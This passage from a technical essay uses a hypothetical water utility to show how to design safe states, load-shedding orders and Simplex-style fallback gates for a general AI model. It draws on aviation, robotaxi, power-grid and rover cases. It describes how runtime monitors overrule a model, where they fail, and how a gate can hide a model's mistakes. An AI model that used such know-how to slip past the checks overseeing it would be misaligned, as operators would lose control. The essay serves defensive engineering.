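But even a parked rover needs a working link to Earth. Jspace News' *Perseverance and Mars Odyssey halt science over faults* (2026) reported that in November 2026 both radios that Perseverance uses to relay data through orbiters were out of use, and the mission paused its science. The rover could still communicate with Earth directly. Mars Odyssey, a NASA orbiter, paused its science the same month after a wheel that helps control its orientation stopped spinning. An orbiter has no equivalent of parking, because it has to control which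 way it faces even when its instruments are off.

### Aircraft that give up protections in steps

An airliner in flight needs a reduced mode, a planned way of running with fewer capabilities than normal. Airbus fly-by-wire aircraft have several. The pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces according to a set of rules called a control law. When the computers lose information that a law depends on, they switch to a simpler law.

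The main difference for the pilot is in the protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, called the angle of attack, and loses much of its lift. On the Airbus A330, the laws work roughly like this:

| Control law | Effect of the sidestick | Protection against a stall |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The computers turn stick movements into a smooth manoeuvre | The computers limit the angle of attack, even if the pilot pulls the stick fully back |
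| Alternate | Much the same for climbing and descending; after some failures, direct control of rolling | A warning sounds, but the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Direct | The control surfaces move in proportion to the stick | A warning sounds, and the pilot also has to trim the aircraft by hand |

Removing a protection after a fault can be safer than keeping it, because a protection that acts on false readings can be worse than none. In October 2008, a faulty unit on a Qantas A330 sent false angle-of-attack readings to the flight computers while the aircraft was in normal law. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau found that the computers twice pushed the nose down, injuring more than 100 people. For the same reason, a gate that checks a model's pump schedules shouldn't keep overruling the staff after it has lost the tank-level readings.

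When a system gives up a protection, the crew have to do more of the work and understand what they have lost. Air France flight 447, an A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. This account follows the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the controls dropped from normal to alternate law. The pilot flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, slowed and stalled. The airspeed readings recovered within about a minute. The stall warning at one point sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but the crew never identified the stall. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

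The second pilot read the words "alternate law" aloud within half a minute, so the crew had been told of the change, but they seem not to have grasped what it meant for the next few seconds. In normal law, a pilot who pulls the stick fully back gets the steepest angle that the computers allow, whereas in alternate law the same movement can stall the aircraft. Nobody can know whether the pilot was relying on the lost protection, and the investigators also pointed to startle, poor coordination and a lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude.

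The warning system added to the confusion. At very low measured speeds, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid, which silenced the stall warning. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning briefly started again.

At the water utility, a screen that announced "reduced mode 2" would repeat part of this mistake. If staff are running the pumps by hand after the model goes offline, a useful message would be "Nothing will stop the tank from falling below a third. Start the pump by 14:00." Staff also need to practise with that screen, because otherwise most will first see it during an emergency.

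### When every car stops

A driverless car's safe state is much closer to a stop. SAE International, the engineering society that publishes the standard levels of driving automation, calls it a minimal risk condition. Its 2021 standard, J3016, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when the car cannot or should not continue its trip. The car may stop in its lane or pull off the road. The definition covers the risk of a crash on one trip, but not the harm to a city when many cars are stopped at once.

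On 20 December 2025, a power failure put traffic lights out across San Francisco. It affected 130,000 customers at its peak, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Cars from Waymo's driverless taxi service got stuck at major intersections. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

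Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars treat dead traffic lights as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car may sometimes request confirmation before crossing, and the blackout caused a spike in these requests. The backlog delayed the answers, which added to congestion on streets that were already overwhelmed. As the city urged people to stay off the roads, Waymo paused the service, had its cars pull over and park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It did not say how many cars got stuck or for how long. It also did not describe a car waiting for an answer as being in a minimal risk condition, though a car stopped for either reason can block the traffic behind it.

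An invented fleet shows how a sensible precaution can jam a city. Suppose 500 cars are on the road and the staff can answer 600 requests an hour. On a normal day each moving car sends one request an hour, and the staff keep up easily. In a blackout, each moving car sends four. A car that is waiting for an answer stands still and sends no more requests, so the queue grows until the number of cars still moving falls to

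M = S / r,

where S is the number of requests the staff can answer in an hour and r is the number each moving car sends in an hour. Here M is 600 / 4 = 150. The other 350 cars are standing in the street, and each waits about 35 minutes for an answer. Doubling the staff would still leave 200 cars standing.

Halving the number of requests has the same effect on M as doubling the staff, and it costs less. Waymo's main fix was to reduce requests by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Waymo said it had set up the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was smaller, and that they had worked in smaller outages. The drawback of sending fewer requests is that people check fewer of the cars' decisions.

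Stanford CIS, a technology research centre at Stanford Law School, pointed out that some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have to free them in a particular order. That is hard if the remote assistance system treats each car as a separate case.

Waymo has had similar trouble since, for different reasons. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, heavy traffic stranded dozens of its cars in San Francisco's Presidio, a large park. Some ran out of power and had to be towed (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). A stopped car may avoid a crash, but it can still run out of power. The city's mayor took the matter up with the state (Barmann, *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, 2026). In November, cars that couldn't get through flooded streets caused more jams, and Waymo paused the service again (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service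 in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Pausing the service is a safe state for the whole fleet, but it only works if the cars can still reach somewhere to park.

### Testing a proposed safe state

These cases suggest four questions to ask about any proposed safe state. At the water utility, the two obvious candidates give quite different answers.

| Question | Turn both pumps off | Let the PLCs run the pumps |
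|---|---|---|
| How long can it last? | Two hours, if the tanks are a third full and demand is normal | Weeks or longer, if crews maintain the pumps |
| What does it use up? | The water in the tanks | Electricity, chlorine and the life of the pumps |
| Who must act next? | The operator on duty, within two hours | The operator on duty, before supplies run low or a pump needs service |
| What if every unit does it at once? | Both halves of the town run short together | Both pumps may start at the same moment |

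The time limit should assume bad conditions, such as the 80 minutes the tanks would last on a hot day. It also has to be longer than the time someone would take to respond. If the nearest operator lives an hour away and the alarm takes half an hour to reach them, 80 minutes isn't enough, and turning the pumps off is no longer a safe state.

The utility should also count the resources it needs to maintain the safe state. A safe state that relies on a battery-powered radio lasts no longer than the battery. Staff time may run short too. If losing the model sends every customer message, repair order and alarm to the same two people, they will face a backlog like the one Waymo's staff had, and a pump alarm may have to wait behind routine messages.

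"The operator will respond" is a weak answer to who acts next, because it doesn't name a person or cover the case where nobody responds. New Horizons has a second safe state that it enters if the first doesn't lead to contact with Earth. The utility could set its alarm to call a second person after 15 minutes and the fire department after an hour, so firefighters at least know the reserve may be low.

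The last question is the easiest to miss, because engineers usually test one unit at a time. The model saves money by letting both tanks run down while electricity is expensive. If the utility loses the model in the early evening, both tanks may be below half full, in which case both PLCs will start their pumps at once. Electric motors draw several times their normal current as they start. If the pumps share a power supply, the surge could trip a breaker and stop them both. Engineers would not find this problem by testing either PLC alone. A timer that makes the second pump wait a minute would fix it.

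## Shedding in a planned order: the example of power grids

A service may lose only part of its access to its general model. If the water utility's provider ran short of computing capacity and answered half the usual number of requests, the utility would have to choose which jobs would go without the model. Power grid operators face the same problem when a large power station fails. Within seconds, automatic switches disconnect some customers, in an order that engineers set long before, so that the rest keep their supply.

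### Why the frequency falls

Grids store little electricity, so generators have to produce power at the rate customers use it. In Europe the large generators spin in step and produce a current that alternates 50 times a second, a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz). If one power station fails, customers keep drawing the same power. The remaining generators supply the difference from the energy of their rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

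A simplified form of what engineers call the swing equation gives the speed of the fall:

df/dt = ΔP × f0 / (2H),

where df/dt is the fall in Hz per second, ΔP is the missing power as a fraction of demand, and f0 is the normal frequency. H, the inertia constant, is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning machines could meet the whole demand. The 2 is there because this energy depends on the square of the speed, so slowing the machines by 1% releases about 2% of it.

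Suppose H is 4 seconds and the grid loses 10% of its power. The frequency falls by 0.1 × 50 / 8 = 0.625 Hz per second. If nothing else responds, it reaches 48.8 Hz, the level at which Britain starts to disconnect customers, in 1.2 / 0.625 = 1.9 seconds. A grid with fewer heavy spinning machines has a lower H and therefore less time. In *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, Rouco (2026) calculated an H of about 2.3 seconds for Spain on the day of its blackout. At that value, the frequency would reach 48.8 Hz in 1.1 seconds after the same loss.

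The grid has to cut off some customers within seconds because generators disconnect to avoid damage when the frequency falls too far, which makes the shortage worse. No control room operator could choose within two seconds which customers to cut off, so engineers use relays. Each relay measures the local frequency and opens a switch when that frequency drops below a preset level, without instructions from the control room or other relays. The frequency is nearly the same across the whole grid, so relays hundreds of kilometres apart act at about the same time.

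In England and Wales the relays act in nine stages, according to *GB power system disruption on 9 August 2019* (2020) by E3C, a partnership of the British government, the energy regulator and the industry. The first stage disconnects 5% of demand at 48.8 Hz and the second another 5% at 48.75 Hz. The remaining stages continue down to 47.8 Hz, by which point the relays have disconnected 60%. In the worked example, the first two stages would remove exactly the missing 10%, and the frequency would stop falling there if the relays acted instantly. The stages used to extend down to 47 Hz, but in 2007 engineers moved them closer together because they feared the last ones would act too late.

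Grid frequency usually falls more slowly than the equation suggests, because backup generators and batteries add power and many motors draw less as they slow down. The fall can also speed up if more generators disconnect before it stops. The equation treats the grid as a single spinning machine and ignores voltage, which mattered in Spain.

### Britain, 9 August 2019

Late in the afternoon of 9 August 2019, lightning struck a transmission line in Cambridgeshire. The line's protection cleared the fault within 80 milliseconds, but the grid still lost more than 1,130 megawatts (MW) of generation within about a second, from an offshore wind farm, part of a gas power station and many small generators, according to the energy regulator Ofgem's *9 August 2019 power outage report* (2020). The grid's frequency then fell fast enough to trigger the protection on more small generators, which disconnected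 them. The total loss reached about 1,500 MW, but the grid operator had backup for only 1,000 MW.

The backup stopped the fall in frequency at 49.1 Hz after 25 seconds. About a minute after the lightning, another turbine at the gas power station shut down, more small generators disconnected, and the frequency dropped below 48.8 Hz. The first stage of relays cut off 1.15 million customers, reducing demand on the local networks by 892 MW. The frequency was back at 50 Hz within five minutes of the lightning, and everyone had power again within 45 minutes.

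Shedding one stage of the nine was enough to save the rest of the grid. But although 892 MW was shed, demand on the national grid fell by only 350 MW, apparently because another 550 MW of small generators went offline at the same moment, most of them probably in the areas that the relays disconnected. Ofgem found that some of the generators the relays cut off were supposed to be supplying backup power.

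The relays also cut off two hospitals, Newcastle airport and some water pumping stations. Each relay controls the supply to an area, so it generally can't keep one building connected while cutting off the rest. E3C noted that no rule required network companies to protect essential users, and that the industry had no agreed definition of an essential service. The harm depended mostly on whether the customers' own backup power worked. The hospitals' generators started, but at one water company the backup supply for some booster pumps didn't switch on automatically, and 3,000 customers had low water pressure. Ofgem said network companies should consider how to keep critical sites out of the early stages of disconnection, but accepted that this would be hard to do in every case.

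The railways had the worst disruption, most of which the relays did not cause. On one operator's lines, 29 trains shut down when the frequency fell below 49 Hz because their own protection systems were too sensitive. Drivers could reset some of them from this safe state, but 22 stayed locked until a technician came. The stopped trains blocked the lines into two of London's main stations, and delays lasted until Sunday.

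### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

Relays also shed load in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, but nearly 60 million people still lost power. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) concludes that this was the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, convened the panel of 49 experts, and its two leaders came from operators that the blackout did not affect.

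Frequency depends on the balance between generation and demand, but voltage varies from place to place and tends to rise on lines that carry little power. Generators can hold it down by absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth through the lines without doing useful work. Spanish rules didn't require most wind and solar plants to adjust how much they absorbed as the voltage changed, and some conventional power stations absorbed less than they should have.

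That morning the operators were also dealing with oscillations, in which power swung back and forth across the European grid. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) points out that their standard measures against the oscillations made the voltage problem worse. These included cutting exports to France, which left less power flowing through the lines. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected, and the grid lost 355 MW of generation. The plants behind the transformer were no longer absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose again and other plants disconnected. The grid lost another 727 MW near Badajoz 19 seconds later, and 928 MW more across several provinces almost immediately after that.

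With so much generation gone, the frequency fell and the shedding began. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, gives the steps. The scheme sensibly started with pumps that store energy by lifting water into reservoirs, since pumping can easily be delayed. It disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps at 49.5 Hz and another 588 MW at 49.3 Hz. At 49 Hz it started on large industrial customers and the local networks. INESC TEC, a Portuguese research institute, describes the same order, with customers who had agreed to interruptions disconnected before those on local networks.

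But disconnecting customers left the lines carrying even less power. That raised the voltage further, and more generators disconnected. The Spanish grid collapsed at 12:33:24, less than half a minute after the transformer failed.

Red Eléctrica has an interest in how people explain the blackout and blames power stations for much of it, but research funded by power companies agrees with it about the shedding. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, concludes that shedding tends to worsen high voltage and speed up a collapse. Rouco, whose work the same companies commissioned, compares the blackout with a day in December 2001 when heavy demand pulled Spanish voltages dangerously low. Shedding load raises voltage, which helps in conditions like those of 2001 but worsened the high voltage in 2025.

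The shedding probably didn't decide the outcome, because by Red Eléctrica's account the grid had already lost too much generation to recover. Shunt reactors, coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, could have helped earlier. Spanish operators switched them by hand. According to ENTSO-E, only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32, and there was no time to connect the rest. EPRI notes that the French grid operator has automated about half of its equipment of this kind. ENTSO-E recommends updating the automatic defences to handle fast changes in voltage.

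### Islands and black starts

If shedding isn't enough, a grid can still split into parts that run alone, with the lines between them disconnected. This is called islanding. An island survives only if it can generate enough power for its customers, or shed enough of them to match its supply. On 24 July 2021, Spain and Portugal ran separately from the rest of Europe for about an hour. Some customers lost power, but the defences worked, according to the *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) from ACER, the European Union's agency for energy regulators.

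In 2025, the ordinary lines to France opened when the frequency reached 48.46 Hz. By then Spain and Portugal were losing generation too fast to keep their grid running on its own, but the separation stopped the collapse from spreading through France and left France able to supply power for the restart. Cutting off only the troubled part of Spain would have been much harder. Red Eléctrica argues that nobody could have known which generators and customers would end up on each side, so the healthy part might have failed too. EPRI also calls deliberately splitting a grid in this way very risky.

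Restarting a dead grid is difficult because most power stations need electricity for their own pumps, fans and controls. Engineers therefore begin with stations that can start without the grid, often hydroelectric ones, in a process called a black start. Each of these stations supplies a small separate section of the grid, called an island. Engineers add other stations and blocks of customers to each island, increasing generation and demand together, before joining the islands. Spain had eight islands running by 15:30, although some first attempts failed, according to Power Peak Digest. Connections to France and Morocco also helped. The Spanish transmission grid was fully restored at 04:00 the next day.

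Reconnecting customers too early can undo the recovery. In Britain in 2019, two network companies reconnected some customers before the grid operator told them to, because of how they had configured their systems. The frequency recovered anyway, but Ofgem, the energy regulator, judged that the early reconnections could have put the recovery at risk.

### Ranking the model's jobs

The water utility can use much of this approach when model capacity runs short. Suppose the model normally handles ten requests a minute, in the order they arrive, and a separate small program sends the requests for each job. Each program measures how long its requests wait for an answer and stops calling the model when the wait reaches a preset limit.

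| Job | Requests a minute | What happens without the model | Limit on the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft reports | 2 | The reports are late | 1 minute |
| Answer billing questions | 3 | Customers wait for a person | 2 minutes |
| Schedule the pumps | 1 | The PLCs take over and electricity costs more | 3 minutes |
| Write repair orders | 2 | A dispatcher writes them | 4 minutes |
| Find contamination reports among customers' messages | 2 | Staff read every message | 5 minutes |

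Now the provider cuts the utility to five requests a minute. Requests arrive twice as fast as the model answers them, so the wait grows by a minute every minute. The drafting program stops after one minute, and the billing program stops about 100 seconds later. The other three jobs send five requests a minute between them, which is as many as the model can answer, so the wait stays at two minutes. Without any shedding, a message about petrol in the water that arrived an hour after the cut would be behind 300 other requests and would wait another hour.

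A two-minute wait leaves little margin, as 49.2 Hz did on Britain's grid just before the extra turbine failed. The utility can shorten the queue by passing the billing questions already in it to staff.

Pump scheduling comes early in this order, even though keeping water in the tanks is essential, because the PLCs can take over. The order should reflect how much harm follows when the model stops doing a job, which depends on both how essential the job is and how well the substitute does it. The hospitals in 2019 had little trouble during their power cut because their generators started. If nobody had tested the PLCs, pump scheduling would belong near the end of the order.

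A simpler design would put contamination messages at the front of the queue and let everything else wait. This works well as long as the program managing the queue is running properly. The small programs are a useful second defence because each can act even if the queue manager has failed, and because they stop low-priority requests at the source instead of letting them pile up and be sent again.

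The British relays show why the blocks should be small. If all five jobs share one account with the provider, a limit on the account affects them all, and revoking its password will cut off the contamination check along with the report drafting. Separate accounts would let the utility shed one job at a time. The utility should also look for anything useful inside a block, like the backup generators that the relays disconnected. If customers report burst pipes through the billing chat, shedding the chat will also cut off those reports.

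The order will also go out of date. EPRI reports that over the past five years, shedding schemes in several countries have disconnected less load than their operators expected, partly because demand patterns had changed. Many operators used to check their sheddable load only once a year or less. Some now display the figure in their control rooms. At the utility, staff may give the model new jobs every month, and a job that isn't on the list will keep taking capacity from the others.

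When capacity returns, the utility should restore the most important jobs first and add the others only as they fit. If the provider raises the limit to eight requests a minute and all five jobs resume, the queue will start growing again, so drafting has to stay off until the limit is back to ten. The utility also needs printed instructions for restarting the agent, as its equivalent of a black start plan.

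The Spanish blackout suggests a more serious problem, that an order designed for one failure can do harm in another. The table's order suits a model that is short of capacity but otherwise sound. If the staff suspect that someone has tampered with the model, shedding drafting and billing first would leave it looking for contamination reports and writing repair orders. They should instead withdraw it from every job as fast as they can. If they can't do that all at once, they should start with the jobs where a wrong answer would do the most harm, which nearly reverses the table's order. The utility therefore needs a separate order for loss of trust, and a person has to invoke it, because a tampered model may answer as quickly as ever.

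### Where the comparison fails

Disconnecting a megawatt of homes has the same effect on a grid's frequency as disconnecting a megawatt of factories. A general model's jobs are not interchangeable in this way, because one pump schedule may take as much computing as 50 billing answers. The number of requests is therefore only a rough guide to how much capacity shedding each job would free.

The jobs may also depend on each other. Suppose the model's reports include a daily summary of the crews' notes, and the repair-order program uses the summary to identify pipes that still need work. If drafting stops first, as in the table, the model may send crews to pipes they mended yesterday. The utility would have to keep producing the summary for as long as it issues repair orders, or let the repair-order program read the notes directly. A power grid has some dependencies of this kind, such as pumping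 stations that need electricity, but the relays can restore the frequency regardless of them. For a general model, the operator has to work through the dependency map before setting the shedding order.

Another advantage of the relays is that they can all measure the grid's frequency, which directly reflects the shortage. Reasoning has no equivalent measure. The wait for an answer comes closest, but it reflects only capacity. If the provider responds to the shortage by switching customers to a smaller model, the wait may get shorter while the answers get worse, and none of the programs in the table would stop. The utility would have to check the quality of each job separately, because it can't tell from a good pump schedule whether the model is missing contamination reports.

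## Fallback controllers and the conditions under which they can take over

When the water utility takes pump scheduling away from the model, the PLC can keep the taps running only if the tank still holds enough water. It can easily refill a half-empty tank, but if the model has let the tank run almost dry, the taps may fail while the pumps are still starting. The utility therefore has to work out beforehand how early the gate must hand control to the PLC.

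Control engineers have a standard design for fallback control, the Simplex architecture. Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed it in the 1990s, when the untrusted component was usually a new version of a factory's software.

### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a research department that found a way to improve a factory's yield with a minor change to its PLC programs. The technician who wrote the programs had left, and the last attempt to change them had stopped the whole process and cost thousands of dollars. The line manager persuaded the company not to install the improvement.

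The usual protection against computer faults is to run copies of a program on several computers and use the majority's output. This doesn't help with upgrades. If engineers upgrade a minority of the copies, the old copies outvote them and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade the majority and the new version has a bug, the system fails.

Sha and colleagues proposed running two different programs instead. These can give different outputs as long as both meet the basic requirements, just as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive. A Simplex system has three parts:

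- The advanced controller performs well, but nobody has verified that it is safe.
- The baseline controller performs less well, but engineers have verified that it keeps the system within its limits if it takes over in time.
- The decision module monitors the system and chooses which controller's commands to carry out.

At the water utility, the general model is the advanced controller, the PLC is the baseline controller and the gate is the decision module. To demonstrate the design, Sha and colleagues had a personal computer balance an upside-down pendulum and invited the audience to rewrite its control program while it ran, adding any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the pendulum's control but couldn't make it worse.

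Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* gives the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal controller runs complex software that was new with that aircraft. Its secondary controller uses rules based on those of the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should fly the aircraft only in conditions that the secondary controller could also handle.

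According to Sha, engineers must verify three properties of such a system: faults in the advanced controller cannot corrupt the baseline controller or the switching software, the baseline controller runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have planned for. None of these properties concerns the quality of the advanced controller, so the design is attractive for general models, which providers replace often.

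*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance* likewise holds that the safety argument for modern AI should rest on the gate, so that engineers can replace the model without repeating the argument. But *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) also warns that a widely used way of certifying these systems breaks that separation. An operator could easily break it by accident, for example by measuring the gate's error rate on one model's schedules and assuming that the rate holds for the next model.

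### The recoverable region

Suppose a small rover's baseline controller can only brake. From speed v, with deceleration a, the rover needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. Phan, Grosu and colleagues, in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, simulated a rover with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and a maximum deceleration of 1.6 metres per second squared, so its longest braking distance was 20 cm. If that rover is heading for a rock 15 cm away at full speed, it hasn't crashed yet, but the baseline controller can no longer stop it in time.

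The recoverable region is the set of conditions from which the baseline controller can still keep the system within its limits. For the rover, it contains every combination of speed and position in which the braking distance is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. In general, a recoverable region R has to meet two conditions:

1. R contains no unsafe state.
2. If the state s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

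Here β(s) is the baseline controller's action in state s, and f gives the state that follows an action. The second condition means that the system stays in the region once the baseline controller takes over, so the controller can keep it safe indefinitely.

The gate carries out the advanced controller's action a only if f(s, a) is in R. Otherwise the baseline controller takes over. If the system starts in R, neither controller can move it out of R, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

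This rule is quite permissive because the gate checks only whether the baseline controller could rescue the system after a command, not whether the command is sensible. In Sha's version, the gate rejects any command that might lead to instability and gives all others the "benefit of doubt". A model could waste a lot of electricity at the water utility without the gate intervening.

### A smaller tank

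The town's tanks each hold about a day's supply, so its gate usually has hours to act. Suppose a neighbouring utility has one smaller tank with a floor area of 400 m² and must keep the water between 1.0 and 5.0 metres deep. Peak demand is 600 m³ an hour. The pumps can deliver 800 m³ an hour but take 10 minutes to start, and the gate checks the level every 5 minutes.

With the pumps off at peak demand, the level falls by 600 / 400 = 1.5 metres an hour. It falls 0.25 metres while the pumps start, so the recoverable region with the pumps off begins at 1.25 metres. The gate has to act before then, because the level could fall another 0.125 metres before the next check. Control must therefore pass to the PLC by

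1.0 + 1.5 × (10 + 5) / 60 = 1.375 metres.

Once the pumps are running, they deliver 200 m³ an hour more than peak demand, which raises the level by half a metre an hour. The gate also has to turn them off by the time the level reaches about 4.83 metres, because the level would rise by 2 metres an hour if demand dropped to nothing at night.

Now suppose the utility requires a person to approve every switch to the PLC, and allows 30 minutes for an answer. The level can fall for 45 minutes instead of 15, so the gate has to ask for approval at

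1.0 + 1.5 × 45 / 60 = 2.125 metres.

Requiring approval for the switch to the PLC means holding more than a quarter of the tank's working range in reserve, compared with less than a tenth for an automatic switch. The tank still runs short if nobody answers in time. An automatic switch seems better here, since switching unnecessarily only raises the electricity bill.

If fighting a large fire pushes demand to 1,000 m³ an hour, no controller can hold the level, because it falls by half a metre an hour even with the pumps at full output. If the pumps are already running, the water stored between 4 metres and 1 metre lasts six hours.

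Strictly speaking, the recoverable region is empty during the fire, because the baseline controller can't keep the tank above 1 metre indefinitely. The utility has to choose a time limit instead. Suppose it wants to get through a two-hour fire that starts while the pumps are off. The level would fall by 2.5 metres an hour for the first 15 minutes and by half a metre an hour after that, a total of 1.5 metres. Because a fire could start at any time, the gate would always have to keep the level above 2.5 metres before one starts.

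A broken pump can have the same effect as a fire. If the utility has two equal pumps and one fails, the other delivers only 400 m³ an hour, and ordinary peak demand lowers the level by half a metre an hour. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that Simplex copes well with software failures, but that a physical failure can change how the system behaves, so the original design may no longer work. A gate that still used the 1.375-metre limit would approve schedules that the remaining pump couldn't recover from. The gate should read each pump's status and adjust its own limits, because a crew repairing a pump at night probably won't think to update them.

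### Several fallbacks in one system

Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) built *SOTER*, a programming framework that lets engineers make a separate Simplex module for each hazard and then combine the modules. They tested it on a drone that patrolled a city. One module kept planned routes clear of buildings, another kept the drone close to its route, and a third landed it before the battery ran out.

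The battery module applies the switching rule by calculating the most charge the drone could use over the next two check intervals. If the remaining charge might not be enough to land from the drone's maximum height, the safe controller lands it immediately. Looking two checks ahead ensures that the safe controller runs at least once while the drone still has enough charge to land. Under the same rule, the neighbouring utility's gate would look 10 minutes ahead instead of 5 and switch at 1.5 metres.

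Desai and colleagues proved that if each module meets its own conditions and no two modules control the same output, the combined system keeps all the guarantees. They left for future work the case where one fallback works only if another module switches too. A water utility could easily have this problem. If the PLC starts pumping at full output, the chlorine dose has to rise as well, and a dosing program that is still following the model's schedule would add too little.

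In simulation, the drone took an average of 10 seconds to fly a test route with the advanced controller alone, which sometimes caused collisions. It took 24 seconds with the safe controller alone and 14 with the two combined. Over 104 hours of simulated flight, the safe controllers took over and avoided a potential failure 109 times. The drone also crashed 34 times, and each time the decision module had ordered the switch but the computer didn't run the safe controller soon enough.

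So the takeover came too late in roughly a quarter to a third of the dangerous situations, depending on whether the two counts overlap. The proof assumed that programs would run on schedule, which the ordinary operating system in the test didn't guarantee. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system would prevent these crashes, but they didn't test one. The neighbouring utility relies on a similar assumption about its pumps. If poor maintenance makes them take 20 minutes to start instead of 10, the level could drop to 0.75 metres even if the gate switches on time.

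### Retraining the advanced controller

In the original Simplex design, once the baseline controller took over, it stayed in control until someone re-enabled the advanced one. Phan and colleagues added a way for the advanced controller, a neural network, to improve and then take control again. While the baseline controller runs the system, the network keeps generating actions, but the system doesn't carry them out. A training program penalises the network for any action that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region.

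The simulated rover ran from 10,000 random starting points, and the baseline controller took over in 456 of the runs. The network was then tested without its gate from another 1,000 starting points. Before retraining, it proposed an unrecoverable action in 100 of these runs. After retraining, it did so in 8, and the number of runs in which it reached its target rose from 865 to 970.

Phan and colleagues also simulated an artificial pancreas, which gives insulin to people with diabetes. The system cannot remove insulin from the patient, so the baseline controller can only turn the pump off. The gate therefore has to block an excessive dose before the pump delivers it. A deliberately undertrained network proposed unrecoverable doses in all 1,000 test runs before retraining and in none afterwards.

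Another experiment showed that a gate can hide mistakes from the people training a model. On a simulated pendulum, networks that learned only from the gate's corrected actions proposed an unrecoverable action in every test run, while networks that were also penalized for their own bad proposals never did. A utility usually can't retrain its provider's model, but it can record rejected schedules and use them to test the next model.

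Retraining the model has limited benefit as preparation for withdrawing it. Retraining makes takeovers rarer but does not improve the baseline controller, and staff may have had less practice with that controller by the time the model is withdrawn.

### Using a baseline that nobody has verified

Verifying a baseline controller can be the hardest part of building a Simplex system. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, avoid it by checking the baseline controller's plans during operation instead. The baseline could then be another neural network, or a program that an AI wrote. At each step:

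1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that starts with this command and ends somewhere safe, such as a car parked at the roadside.
3. The gate simulates the plan.
4. If the plan is safe, the gate stores it and carries out the first command. If the plan is unsafe, or the simulation takes too long, the gate continues with the last plan it stored.

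The system always keeps a checked plan in storage, so it stays safe even if both controllers are wrong. This guarantee depends on an accurate model of the system and a safe initial plan.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design on simulated F-16 fighters flying towards each other across a circle. The baseline controller used neural networks from a collision-avoidance system meant for two aircraft. With three aircraft, the original system let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, above the required 1,500. With fifteen aircraft, the smallest gap was 1,500.5 feet. In a later version of the work, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Multi-Agent CPS*, Sheikhi, Mehmood and colleagues caution that the method doesn't suit systems whose checks often run out of time, because performance suffers.

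Under this design, operators who lose trust in a model can still follow its last plan if the gate has simulated the plan and found it safe, and if they still trust the gate and its sensors. Without the gate's check, replaying the plan would normally be a mistake.

But the plan has to end in a safe state. A car can park, but no fixed pump setting keeps a water tank safe indefinitely. The tank overflows at night if the last command leaves the pumps on and runs dry if it leaves them off. The only good last command is to hand control to the programmable logic controller (PLC), so the utility still needs a verified baseline controller.

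### What caution costs

A baseline controller that is simple enough to verify may perform badly, and a gate that guards a small recoverable region will keep interrupting a good model. Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) explain in *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* that no method can calculate exactly, in every case, which states such a system can reach. Verification tools overestimate the reachable states, so the region that engineers can prove safe is smaller than the real one, which causes some of the unnecessary interruptions.

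Their solution is to enlarge the region while the system runs. When the advanced controller's next action would take the system outside the known region, a program checks whether the baseline controller could recover from the new state. If it could, the program adds that state to the region and allows the action. If not, the program can look for a patch, a short series of actions that would bring the system back.

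Maderbacher and colleagues tested this on two simulated water tanks joined by a pipe, and on a simulated racing car at the Spielberg and Silverstone tracks. For the car, calculating the first region took about 20 minutes. Each extension took less than a second and an ordinary check about 10 milliseconds. The region needed many extensions in the first lap and far fewer later. Finding patches took much longer: 4 hours for ten laps of Spielberg and 18 for Silverstone. Engineers would therefore have to do it in a simulator beforehand.

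Enlarging the region can't help when the model's goal conflicts with the safety limit. In the tank test, one advanced controller always tried to add more water, so the tanks ended up nearly full and control switched rapidly between the two controllers.

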